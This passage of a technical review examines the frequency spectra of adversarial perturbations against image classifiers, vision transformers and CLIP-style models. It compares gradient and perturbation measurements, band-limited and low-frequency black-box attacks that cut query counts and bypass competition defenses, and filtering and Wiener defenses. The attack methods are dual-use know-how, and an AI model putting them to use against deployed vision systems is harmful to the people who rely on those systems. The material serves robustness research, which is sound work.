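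Some of the remainder lies at frequencies that the gradient does not contain. The signs of a sine wave with 2 cycles, for example, form a square wave, which also contains waves with 6, 10 and 14 cycles. If a noise-like gradient on a 32 × 32 grid has all its energy in the central 16 × 16 block of the frequency map, taking signs moves about 25% of the energy outside the block. If a gradient has only high frequencies, taking signs moves some of the energy to lower ones. Taking signs therefore flattens a concentrated spectrum, while a flat spectrum stays flat.

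PGD's random starting point has a similar effect. If the attacker draws each starting value uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the perturbation begins as noise with a flat spectrum and a third of the maximum energy. Later steps overwrite much of this noise, but not necessarily all.

### Standard and adversarially trained classifiers

Yin and colleagues (2019) measured the spectra of PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10. The perturbations for a classifier with standard training had energy spread evenly across frequencies, so they were high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. Most of the energy was at low frequencies when the classifier was adversarially trained, much like the spectrum of natural images.

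If the perturbation's spectrum had exactly the same shape as the image's, the attack would disturb every frequency of the image by the same proportion. The adversarially trained classifier's gradients are probably even more concentrated than the perturbations, assuming the attack used only the signs of the gradients, because taking signs tends to spread energy across frequencies. For the same reason, the standard classifier's gradients could mildly favor low or high frequencies even though its perturbations have a flat spectrum.

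Yin and colleagues suggest that the shift to low frequencies might explain why the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers often look meaningful to people. Researchers who generate pictures to show what a network has learned sometimes optimise them in the low frequencies because this favours recognisable shapes.

Two years later, Maiya and colleagues measured gradients instead of perturbations. They computed how a classifier's highest class score changes with each value of the perturbation, took the DCT, and averaged over the validation images. In CIFAR-10 classifiers with standard training, the gradients were strongest towards the high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. In standard classifiers for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version with 64 × 64 pixel images), the gradients already lay in the low to middle frequencies,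 and adversarial training concentrated them further.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether image size could explain the difference, since the same number of cycles counts as high-frequency in a small image and low-frequency in a large one. They report similar behaviour for classifiers trained on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, for a second network design (VGG-16), and for L2 attacks.

Their plots use histogram equalisation, which assigns colours roughly by rank, so they show which frequencies had larger gradients but not how much larger. A 5% difference may look as large as a fivefold one. This might be why CIFAR-10 gradients look high-frequency in these plots while the perturbations that Yin and colleagues measured look uniform.

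Maiya and colleagues also give too little support for the step from gradients to perturbations. They state that the DCT of the gradient is proportional to the DCT of the perturbation "from chain rule". But the chain rule shows only that the derivative with respect to the perturbation equals the derivative with respect to the image, because the classifier receives their sum. It does not determine which perturbation an attacker will choose. The perturbation is proportional to the gradient when the attack takes a single L2 step, but the paper's main plots are for L-infinity PGD, which takes many steps and uses only the sign of the gradient at each one.

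There is also a difference between the highest class score and the loss. Let $z_j$ be the score for class $j$ and $p_j$ the probability that the classifier assigns to it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_j\big(p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=y]\big)\,\nabla_x z_j$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The factors in brackets add up to zero. A pattern that raises all scores equally therefore has a strong gradient for the highest score but none for the loss. A frequency could look important in the plots of Maiya and colleagues and still receive no energy from an attack. Their L2 test deals with the problem of signs but not with this one.

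Direct measurements nevertheless support their main conclusion. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports the spectra of 20-step PGD perturbations with a limit of 8/255, all from the same network design, ResNet-18. For classifiers with standard training, the spectra differed significantly across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet.

The same experiments included classifiers trained only on images blurred to keep the central 16 × 16 block of frequencies, or 32 × 32 for TinyImageNet. The attack was not restricted to these frequencies, yet its energy was more concentrated at low frequencies than with standard training, and for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet the outline of the retained block was visible in its spectrum. This would be expected of a linear classifier whose weights start at zero, because training only adds multiples of the training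 images to the weights, so frequencies missing from every image never enter them. Deep networks need not behave this way, but these seem to have done so to a large extent.

A change in training can alter the spectrum for the same test images and network design, so Maiya and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples are "simply dataset dependent" is too strong. A low-frequency spectrum also does not mean that the classifier is robust. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained on blurred images had a robust accuracy of 0.05% against this attack, compared with 51.69% for the adversarially trained one.

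### Damage relative to the image

At first sight, the rise in damage with frequency that Pei and colleagues measured contradicts the low-frequency results for ImageNet. Their tests covered PGD under both kinds of limit, AutoAttack and several perturbation sizes. The classifiers were ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Their appendix defines the two kinds of damage as

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{|\hat x_{\mathrm{adv}}|-|\hat x|}{|\hat x|}\right|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\,\big|\phi_{\mathrm{adv}}-\phi_x\big|$$

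where $\hat x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the spectrum of the attacked image, $\phi_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and $\phi_x$ are the phases of the attacked and clean images, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. Both measures are relative to the image, since a given perturbation also turns the phase further where the image is weak.

The damage relative to the image can rise with frequency even as the perturbation's energy falls. Suppose an ImageNet perturbation's amplitudes fall as $1/\sqrt f$, so a wave with 16 cycles has 1/16 of the power of a wave with one cycle. Measured by energy per coefficient, this perturbation is low-frequency. But the image's amplitudes fall faster, as $1/f$, so the ratio of perturbation amplitude to image amplitude grows as $\sqrt f$ and is four times as large at 16 cycles as at one. In general, the relative damage rises with frequency whenever the perturbation's spectrum falls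 less steeply than the image's.

The results of Maiya and colleagues and of Pei and colleagues are therefore compatible. Pei and colleagues' results rule out perturbations whose energy falls off with frequency as steeply as that of photographs, but they do not distinguish a flat spectrum from a moderately low-frequency one. Very different classifiers show the same trend, which suggests that the steep spectrum of photographs causes much of it.

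The phase formula, if applied literally, counts a 2° turn from 359° to 1° as a change of 358°, because phases run from 0° to 360°. For randomly distributed image phases, this roughly doubles the average of small changes. The curve still rises with frequency, but its values overstate the typical phase error unless the code corrects for the jump.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, also use a relative measure. They subtract the average logarithmic amplitude spectrum of 1,000 clean images from that of their attacked versions and find the differences mainly in the middle to high frequencies, both for a standard and for an adversarially trained classifier. This measure favours high frequencies even more strongly. If image and perturbation both behave like random noise at a given frequency, and the perturbation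 has $K$ times the typical amplitude of the image, the average logarithm rises by

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+K^2)\approx\tfrac12K^2$$

For the flat perturbation of 8/255 and the $2/f$ model image from the previous section, the rise is about 250 times as large at 16 cycles as at one.

### Vision transformers and image-text models

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Chen and colleagues compared the two designs by keeping only the frequencies of attacked images within a certain radius, classifying the result, and repeating the test with larger radii.

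For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same on attacked and clean images when the filter kept only low frequencies. As the filter's radius grew, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For transformers, the two accuracies already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. The pattern was similar for FGSM, C&W, PGD and AutoAttack. The experiment shows which frequencies cause errors, and these need not be the ones with the most energy.

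Direct measurements on transformers are older and do not agree. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) used DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small perturbation just large enough to change the class. The perturbations for a vision transformer covered almost the whole spectrum, while those for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, were less spread out. The paper concludes that an attacker needs to affect nearly all frequencies to fool the transformer. That does not follow, because an efficient L2 attack uses every frequency the classifier is sensitive to, even if changing only a few of them would also succeed.

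By contrast, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) attacked the phases of the image and found high-frequency distortion for ResNet-50 and low-frequency distortion for the other models it compared. Shifting the phase of a wave with amplitude $A$ by an angle $\Delta$, while leaving its amplitude unchanged, produces a perturbation of amplitude $2A|\sin(\Delta/2)|$ at that frequency. Shifting all phases equally therefore produces a perturbation with the spectrum of a photograph, which is concentrated at low frequencies. Low-frequency distortion would be expected from a phase attack on almost any classifier, so the ResNet-50 result is more informative.

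The size of the perturbation also matters. In *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023), FGSM shifted the balance of energy towards low frequencies only at the two largest perturbation limits, 0.031 and 0.062. But the paper reports this balance for attacked and clean images, not for the perturbation alone, and a small perturbation can hardly change the balance of a whole image.

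For image-text models, the best evidence concerns gradients. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how strongly CLIP's loss responds to the amplitude of each frequency component in the image. The response extended well into the middle and high frequencies, and the paper reports the same pattern in other large image-text models.

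Changing an amplitude while keeping the phase fixed captures only $|\hat g|\,|\cos\psi|$ of the gradient, where $\psi$ is the difference between the gradient's phase and the image's. If these differences are random, the average is 64% of the gradient's amplitude at every frequency, so the map keeps the shape of the gradient's spectrum. A one-step L2 attack on CLIP should therefore have considerable energy in the middle and high frequencies. An attack that uses the gradient's sign and takes many steps could have a flatter spectrum.

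Nie and colleagues argue that attacks naturally move towards these frequencies because low-frequency attacks are inefficient against CLIP. In the image-text experiments of *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), however, PGD succeeded 79% of the time when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high ones. These tests used a perturbation limit of 8/255, which may have been large enough to hide a difference in efficiency, since Nie and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks were most clearly weaker below 4/255.

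### Attacks other than PGD

Yin and colleagues warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined, because they depend on how the attacker constructs them. For example, *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) found that FGSM left more high-frequency energy than PGD, but this comparison used a single photograph of peppers, which is very little evidence. The difference may also be in total energy rather than spectral shape, because PGD can change some pixel values by less than the limit.

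The L2 form of the C&W attack does not use the sign of the gradient. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) cites earlier work that found C&W perturbations mainly in the middle frequencies. This fits the mechanism for L2 attacks if the classifiers tested were most sensitive to those frequencies, but it does not show that C&W perturbations would have the same spectrum against other classifiers.

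Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, examined FGSM and PGD attacks with wavelet packets. Unlike the ordinary wavelet transform, wavelet packets repeatedly split the fine part of the image as well as the coarse part. In each band, they computed the cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked image, which is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other. After one split, the fine part had changed more than the coarse part. After three, the largest change was in what they call the "high-frequency components of low-frequency bands".

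This similarity is again a relative measure. It is about $1/\sqrt{1+K^2}$ for a perturbation that is unrelated to the image and $K$ times as large as the image within a band. The position of the bands is also uncertain. Keeping the upper half of the frequencies and dropping every other value reverses their order, so the next "upper" half contains the lower of the original frequencies. Zhang and colleagues describe the band produced by taking the upper half three times as the highest, but unless the software re-sorts the bands, it lies between 62.5% and 75% of the way up the frequency axis.

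An attacker can also choose the perturbation's spectrum almost independently of the classifier. Shaar and colleagues alter the compressed code from which a decoder, a network trained to produce images, rebuilds the picture. The resulting perturbations were tightly concentrated near zero frequency, while those of two attacks that change pixels directly, P2FA and GI-FGSM, extended further into the high frequencies. Shaar and colleagues attribute the difference to the decoder, which channels the attack into smooth, structured changes.

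## Which frequencies a classifier is vulnerable to

An attack's spectrum shows the mixture of frequencies that worked best for the attacker, but the attack can also succeed with only part of that mixture. For example, an attack that puts most of its energy into high frequencies can still succeed when restricted to lower ones. To learn whether a classifier is vulnerable in one band, researchers have to perturb only that band and count the errors.

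Keeping to one band costs the attacker less than one might expect. For a small perturbation under an L2 limit of $\varepsilon$, the best attack within a set of frequencies $S$ raises the loss by

$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat g_S\|=\varepsilon\,\|\hat g\|\,\sqrt{s}$$

where $\hat g_S$ is the part of the gradient's spectrum inside $S$ and $s$ is its share of the gradient's energy. A band with a quarter of the energy still allows half the increase in loss, and a band with 10% allows 32%. The attacker can make up the difference with a perturbation $1/\sqrt s$ times as large. Against classifiers with standard training this is often unnecessary, because PGD at the usual limits already brings their accuracy to about zero, probably with room to spare.

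### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues test one frequency at a time, without an attacker. For each pair $(k,l)$ they build a wave $U_{k,l}$, a grid of real numbers whose squares add up to 1 and whose Fourier transform is zero except at $(k,l)$ and its mirror image. They then add the wave to a clean image:

$$\tilde x=x+r\,v\,U_{k,l}$$

Here $v$ is a fixed norm and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Each colour channel gets its own wave. The classifier's error rate on many images perturbed this way sets the colour of the point $(k,l)$. Repeating this for every frequency gives a Fourier heat map, usually with the lowest frequency in the centre. The CIFAR-10 map uses $v=4$ and 1,000 test images. The ImageNet map uses $v=15.7$ and the whole validation set, but covers only the central 63 × 63 square, so it reaches 31 of the 112 possible cycles in each direction.

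These waves are fairly strong, changing pixel values by up to about 45/255 on CIFAR-10 and 25/255 on ImageNet if each channel gets the full norm, but neither their sign nor their phase is optimised against the classifier. A high error rate therefore shows a real weakness at that frequency, but an attack might still succeed where the error rate is low.

The fixed norm also makes the test harsher at high frequencies, where photographs have little energy. In the $2/f$ model image used earlier, a wave of norm 4 has 1.4 times the image's amplitude at one cycle and 23 times at 16 cycles. Some of the apparent robustness at the centre of a heat map, where frequencies are low, may only reflect the greater image content there.

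The CIFAR-10 classifier with standard training made many errors when images were perturbed at any but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues compared it with an adversarially trained classifier and with one trained on images with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation up to 0.1). Both were far more robust than the standard classifier at higher frequencies but less robust at the very lowest. In a second test with random noise of norm 8, the standard classifier had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise occupied only the 3 × 3 square around zero frequency.

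Noise augmentation produced the same trade-off on ImageNet. A classifier trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, had the largest robust area around the centre of the map. Some single waves in the ImageNet map reduced accuracy to below 30%, and at norm 24 some reduced it to below 10%, although a person could still recognise the picture.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* extends the heat maps to more datasets. Standard CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while the TinyImageNet classifier was much more sensitive to low ones. Adversarial training reduced sensitivity at most frequencies, and the remaining weakness was at low frequencies.

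The same work filtered PGD perturbations after generating them, then added the filtered perturbations to the clean images. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part did more damage than the low-frequency part when both came from equally large squares of the spectrum. The opposite was true on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. This test underestimates what an attacker could do in either band, because a filtered perturbation no longer uses its full budget.

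A classifier can also rely on a frequency band without being especially vulnerable to perturbations in it. When the experimenters kept only the central 16 × 16 block of frequencies in clean CIFAR-10 images, the standard classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 47%. The adversarially trained classifier fell only from 82% to 79%, and the one trained on blurred images stayed at about 92%. The last two both rely mainly on low frequencies, but their robustness to PGD differs greatly.

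### Attacks confined to a band

A band-limited attack, one that may use only a chosen range of frequencies, is a stricter test than a heat map because the attacker optimises the perturbation within the band. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, construct one with a mask $m$, a grid of ones for the allowed DCT frequencies and zeros for the others:

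$$P\delta=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(m\odot\mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big)$$

IDCT is the inverse transform and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The attacker maximises $L(x+P\delta,\,y)$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\delta$ is

$$P\,\nabla_x L(x+P\delta,\,y)$$

In practice, the attacker takes the DCT of the ordinary gradient, sets the forbidden frequencies to zero and transforms back.

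Under an L-infinity limit, taking signs moves some energy out of the band. Maiya and colleagues accept this leak to stay compatible with AutoAttack. For a single wave in an 8 × 8 block, between 67% and 100% of the energy stays at the chosen frequency, depending on the wave. Sharma and colleagues apply the mask again at the end, which removes the leak but can push the perturbation over the limit. For example, a square wave of height $\varepsilon$ becomes a sine wave with peaks of about $1.27\,\varepsilon$ once the mask removes its higher-frequency components.

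*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for frequency attacks in which the mask applies to the whole attacked image, not only to the perturbation. The gradient is then computed on a filtered image, and the classifier may respond to that image quite differently than to the unfiltered one. Masking the whole image can therefore produce a different perturbation than applying the same mask to the perturbation alone.

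### Searching among low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, restricted attacks on ImageNet classifiers to the lowest $rd\times rd$ DCT frequencies, where $d$ is the image width in pixels and $r$ is a fraction. They first ran the C&W attack with full access to the gradients. The L2 norms in the table are calculated from the mean squared errors they report.

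| Frequencies allowed | Values to choose | Success rate | Mean squared error | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 2.0 |
| $r=1/8$ | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 3.2 |
| $r=1/16$ | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 4.9 |
| $r=1/32$ | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 4.8 |

At $r=1/8$ the attacker can use only waves of up to about 14 cycles per image, which make up 1/64 of the frequencies. The attack still succeeded every time, with 2.5 times the energy of an unrestricted attack. If the classifier were linear, the energy needed would grow as $1/s$, where $s$ is the share of the gradient's energy in the allowed frequencies, so $s$ would be about 40%. If the gradient's energy were instead spread evenly over all frequencies, the attack would have needed 64 times the energy.

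That concentration matters even more to an attacker without gradients, who has to try random directions. A random perturbation in a band with $n_S$ values changes the loss by a typical amount of $\varepsilon\|\hat g_S\|/\sqrt{n_S}$. With 40% of the gradient's energy in 1/64 of the directions, random low-frequency noise moves the loss about $\sqrt{0.4\times64}\approx5$ times as far as unrestricted noise of the same norm. Restricting perturbations to low frequencies therefore makes a gradient attack somewhat weaker but a random search much stronger. Guo and colleagues observed the second effect in a ResNet-50, where random noise caused the most errors at around $r=1/8$ and the fewest when they allowed all frequencies.

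They then modified two black-box attacks. The boundary attack uses only the predicted class. It starts from a misclassified noise image and moves towards the clean one in random steps, rejecting any step that makes the classification correct. With low-frequency steps, the median number of queries needed to reach a mean squared error of 0.001 fell from 4,020 to 1,128. The other attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to estimate a gradient from the losses of randomly perturbed copies. Its median number of queries to force a chosen wrong class fell from 22,389 to 12,444.

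Only part of the boundary attack's reduction in queries comes from frequency. Guo and colleagues also kept one of its step sizes constant, so their version needs one query per iteration where the original needs two. Dividing the reduction by two to account for this leaves a factor of about 1.8, the same as for NES.

The low-frequency boundary attack also worked against classifiers defended by JPEG compression (quality 75) or a reduction to 3 bits per value, without information about which defence was in place. It reduced the average error to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, while the unrestricted version made no progress.

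Attacks may work better when they combine low frequencies with higher ones than when they use low frequencies alone. Zhang and colleagues later searched combinations of wavelet-packet bands on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Attacks that combined the lowest band with two bands of finer detail had an average success rate of 99%, higher than attacks restricted to a single band.

### Low-frequency attacks on defended classifiers

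Having fewer values to search cannot fully explain the savings that Guo and colleagues found. Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation with four masks that kept the same number of frequencies: the lowest, the highest, those in the middle, or a random selection. The low-frequency mask always gave the highest success rate. The images were 299 pixels wide, and a typical mask kept 128 × 128 frequencies, or 18.3% of the total. The attack was PGD with momentum, which won a 2017 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference.

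The attacks' targets included NASNet, which had standard training, and an adversarially trained classifier that the four best defences in the competition used. Each defence processed the image before classifying it, for example with a trained denoiser or random resizing. Perturbations could be at most 16/255, or 32/255 when the attacker had to force a particular class.

The low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one against NASNet. Against the adversarially trained classifier, it did better with a single step and with ten steps towards a chosen class, but not with ten steps towards any wrong class. An unrestricted attacker can use every perturbation that a band-limited attacker can use under the same limit, so when the restricted attack does better with full access, the unrestricted search has failed to find the better solution. One possible reason is that the high-frequency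 part of the gradient changes quickly from one point to the next, so a large step in that direction is partly wasted.

Against the four complete defences, perturbations computed without knowledge of the processing step succeeded far more often when they were low-frequency. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often against the winning entry, which used the denoiser, as against the same classifier without it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defended ImageNet classifiers were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. They left open whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is inherently difficult to achieve or whether adversarial training had included too few low-frequency examples.

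At 16/255, however, these perturbations were visible. The defended classifiers therefore failed under the competition's rules, but not against changes that nobody could see.

On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies only weakened it. The success rate against an adversarially trained classifier was 54.6% with all frequencies, 46.4% with the lowest 16 × 16 and 26.5% with the lowest 4 × 4. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the images, which limits how varied their spectrum can be. The classifier misclassified 12.9% of clean images. If the success rates include these errors, the lowest quarter of the frequencies (16 × 16) still gave the attacker about 80% of the additional errors.

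### Accuracy under attack at each frequency

Maiya and colleagues attacked each of the 64 DCT frequencies separately and measured the remaining accuracy. They limited perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful against the standard classifier, while low-frequency attacks were more successful against the adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, standard and adversarial training gave the same overall pattern, and adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum. A version of the experiment with AutoAttack and wider frequency bands showed the same trends.

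The ImageNet result suggests that the failure Sharma and colleagues found was not inevitable. However, the two studies used different classifiers, and the earlier one allowed changes four times as large. That difference in size may also explain why Maiya and colleagues call low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on the larger datasets.

The heat maps for ImageNet seem to disagree with these results because the two groups number frequencies differently. Yin and colleagues found the standard classifier robust only at the lowest frequencies, but their map ends at 31 cycles per image. The steps between frequencies in an 8 × 8 block correspond to 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image, so nearly everything on the map falls within the three lowest of the eight block frequencies in each direction, and even a wave at its edge is low-frequency by Maiya and colleagues' definition.

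Maiya and colleagues also tested how much classifiers need each frequency band during training. They divided the 64 frequencies into four bands of 16, deleted a random share of one band from the training images, and tested the trained classifier on ordinary images. They trained one classifier for each band at each of nine deletion rates, or 36 per dataset. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting even a very large share of the highest band had little or no effect on accuracy on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

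Maiya and colleagues take this as further evidence that the importance of a frequency depends on the dataset. But the datasets also differ in the number of classes and probably in training time. The paper's general settings are 350 passes through the training images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for the others. If those settings apply here, a CIFAR-10 classifier would see each low frequency of an image about 35 times despite the deletions, and an ImageNet classifier about 10 times. The experiment also measures which frequencies a classifier needs to learn from, and these may differ from the frequencies where an attack would succeed.

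### Does low-frequency training help?

Maiya and colleagues also adversarially trained one classifier for each of the 64 frequencies, using only attacks at that frequency. They attacked every classifier at every frequency. The classifiers were robust at the frequencies they had trained on, including the low ones. Those trained on middle or high frequencies resisted a broader range of attacks than those trained on low frequencies.

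In another series, a parameter $\lambda$ set the weight of low frequencies in the training attacks. Raising it on TinyImageNet and ImageNet increased robustness and reduced accuracy on clean images, although robustness on ImageNet fell steeply at $\lambda=0.9$. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then collapsed. This fits the earlier finding that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier is most vulnerable at high frequencies, which get little weight in training when $\lambda$ is large.

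Maiya and colleagues' success with low-frequency training agrees with a result from Yin and colleagues, although Maiya and colleagues present it as evidence against them. Maiya and colleagues say that Yin and colleagues claimed such training does not protect a classifier at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on "fog noise", random noise in which each wave has the typical strength it has in a simulated fog used for testing. The classifier's accuracy on fog fell, but the heat maps showed that it had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves.

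The noise did not help against fog because it matched the strength of every wave but left the phases random. In real fog, the waves line up to form smooth banks and patches. Fog also lowers the scene's contrast, so its effect depends on the underlying image. A classifier can therefore learn to ignore random low-frequency noise and still fail on fog.

Training on random noise is also much weaker than training on an attack. A band of 8 × 8 frequencies and three colours has 192 values, so a random perturbation in it typically changes the loss by only $1/\sqrt{192}$, or 7%, as much as the best perturbation of the same norm. Maiya and colleagues trained and tested against optimised perturbations. We can infer little about fog from their result, or about optimised attacks from Yin and colleagues' result.

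### Newer architectures and attacks

Chen and colleagues found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks at low frequencies, but their low-pass filter also damages the clean image, which makes the errors harder to attribute to the perturbation. In a second test, on ResNet-18, they avoided this by combining the low frequencies of the attacked image with the remaining frequencies of the clean one. As they raised the boundary between the two bands, accuracy declined gradually from its clean level to its level under the full attack, for both standard and adversarial training, so no narrow band was responsible for all the errors.

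Both tests divide up an attack that could use every frequency. They show which parts of that attack did the damage, but not how much damage an attack confined to one band could do, since it would put the whole perturbation budget there. Chen and colleagues suggest that simply filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. Their experiments do not support this for an attacker who knows about the filter. Even when the attacker did not know about it, most attacked CIFAR-10 images were still misclassified after filtering.

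Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, seem to be vulnerable in every frequency band. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, low-frequency and high-frequency attacks with similar success rates each changed the model's answer about 95% of the time. Averaged over 400 samples, random noise also made the answers about equally unstable whether it was in the low band, in the high band or across the whole spectrum.

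Nie and colleagues argue that the image-text model CLIP is more vulnerable to perturbations at middle and high frequencies. Their direct measurements of CLIP's sensitivity are better evidence for this than their finding that the gradient for a stronger attack and the gradient for keeping the perturbation low-frequency point in partly opposite directions. If the second objective penalises high-frequency energy, its gradient opposes whatever high-frequency perturbation the attack has already built up, so the same conflict would arise with almost any classifier whose gradient contains some high frequencies.

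*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) offers indirect evidence that the dataset matters for transformers too. It infers from perturbation spectra that a standard vision transformer for ImageNet relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Each spectrum is scaled separately from 0 to 1, so the spectra can be compared in shape but not in strength of response.

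*FastDINOv2* (2025) also uses heat maps, comparing DINOv2, a model trained without labels, with a version whose training starts with coarse image content. The new version made fewer errors over much of the map, with a large improvement near the centre, but was more vulnerable in part of the middle-to-high range. Noise augmentation and adversarial training have a similar trade-off between frequency bands.

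Kouni and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear whether attacks should rely on particular frequencies, and in what way. Their own attack replaces the mask with a weighted limit, $\delta^{T}M\delta\le\varepsilon^2$. To first order, the best perturbation under this limit is

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{T}M^{-1}g}}$$

Kouni and colleagues build $M$ from Gabor patterns, which are short waves with a position, a direction and a frequency. If $M$ instead assigned a weight to each frequency, a large weight would penalize that frequency without forbidding it, and infinite weights outside a band would make the attack band-limited.

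They report that the attack outperforms the unrestricted and frequency-based attacks they compared it with, including on adversarially trained classifiers and classifiers it had no access to. The weights depend only on how much the Gabor patterns overlap, so any match to a classifier's weak frequencies must come from the gradient. The comparison depends on how they scaled the weighted limit to match the ordinary limit of 8/255, since a looser limit would strengthen any attack.

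## Removal by filtering, compression and wavelet shrinkage

The simplest restoration step is a linear filter, such as a blur. It multiplies each frequency of the image by a fixed number, the gain, where 1 leaves the frequency unchanged and 0 deletes it. If $G$ is the gain at some frequency, the surviving perturbation and the restoration distortion there are

$$G\,\hat\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad(G-1)\,\hat x$$

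A filter applies the same gain to the image and the perturbation at each frequency, so it can weaken the attack there only by weakening the image too. A gain of one half removes 75% of the perturbation's energy at that frequency. This figure overstates the filter's protection, because the perturbation's first-order effect on the loss depends on its amplitude and falls only by half.

### The best linear filter

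Let $S$ be the power of the clean image at some frequency and $N$ the power of the perturbation. If their phases are unrelated, the expected squared error after filtering is

$$(1-G)^2S+G^2N$$

The first term is lost image detail and the second is surviving perturbation. The derivative with respect to $G$ is $-2(1-G)S+2GN$, which is zero when

$$G=\frac{S}{S+N}$$

*From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (2020) applies the Wiener filter to semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. The filter is optimal only for one known image and known noise. A defender knows neither, and must estimate both power spectra or their ratio.

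Even a defender who knew the spectra of both the image and the perturbation would benefit little from using a Wiener filter to remove a flat perturbation of 8/255 from the $2/f$ model image. The table gives the Wiener gain for this image and for a smoother one whose amplitudes fall as $2/f^2$.

| Cycles per image | Gain, $2/f$ image | Gain, $2/f^2$ image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
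| 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

In the $2/f$ image, the picture is stronger than the perturbation at every frequency, so deleting any frequency would add more error than it removes. Over the whole 32 × 32 grid, the filter removes about 8% of the perturbation's energy and reduces the total squared error by about 4%.

The result is very different for the smoother image, whose amplitude drops to the level of the perturbation at 8 cycles. The Wiener filter then removes about 85% of the perturbation's energy. Filtering should therefore work much better on a clear sky than on foliage. Most photographs contain some of both, but a Fourier filter has only one gain per frequency for the entire picture.

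The Wiener filter minimises squared error, not classification error. A defender could use a stronger filter and retrain the classifier on blurred images, but the CIFAR-10 classifier trained that way had almost no robustness.

### Deleting part of a known perturbation

In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested how much a defender would gain from a filter that removed a frequency band from the perturbation without changing the image. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs, deleted part of each perturbation, and added the rest back to the clean image. The classifier was a ResNet-152 with about 79% accuracy on clean images.

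One test used a single wavelet split, which produces a coarse band and three fine bands for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Each band has a quarter of the coefficients. The table gives accuracy against PGD for four perturbation limits.

| Bands deleted from the perturbation | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 18% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Fine horizontal | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
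| Fine vertical | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine diagonal | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| All except fine diagonal | 72% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Niu and colleagues found that deleting any single band hardly weakened the attack. The coarse band mattered most, consistent with the low-frequency weakness Maiya and colleagues found in ImageNet classifiers. The attack was still strong when all three fine bands were deleted together, which suggests that removing only fine detail is a poor defence.

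Niu and colleagues conclude that a defence should treat high and low frequencies together. The last row of the table supports a narrower claim, that the fine diagonal part of these perturbations was nearly harmless by itself. The table doesn't include other pairs or triples of bands, so we can't tell from it whether deleting a different set of three bands would have worked as well.

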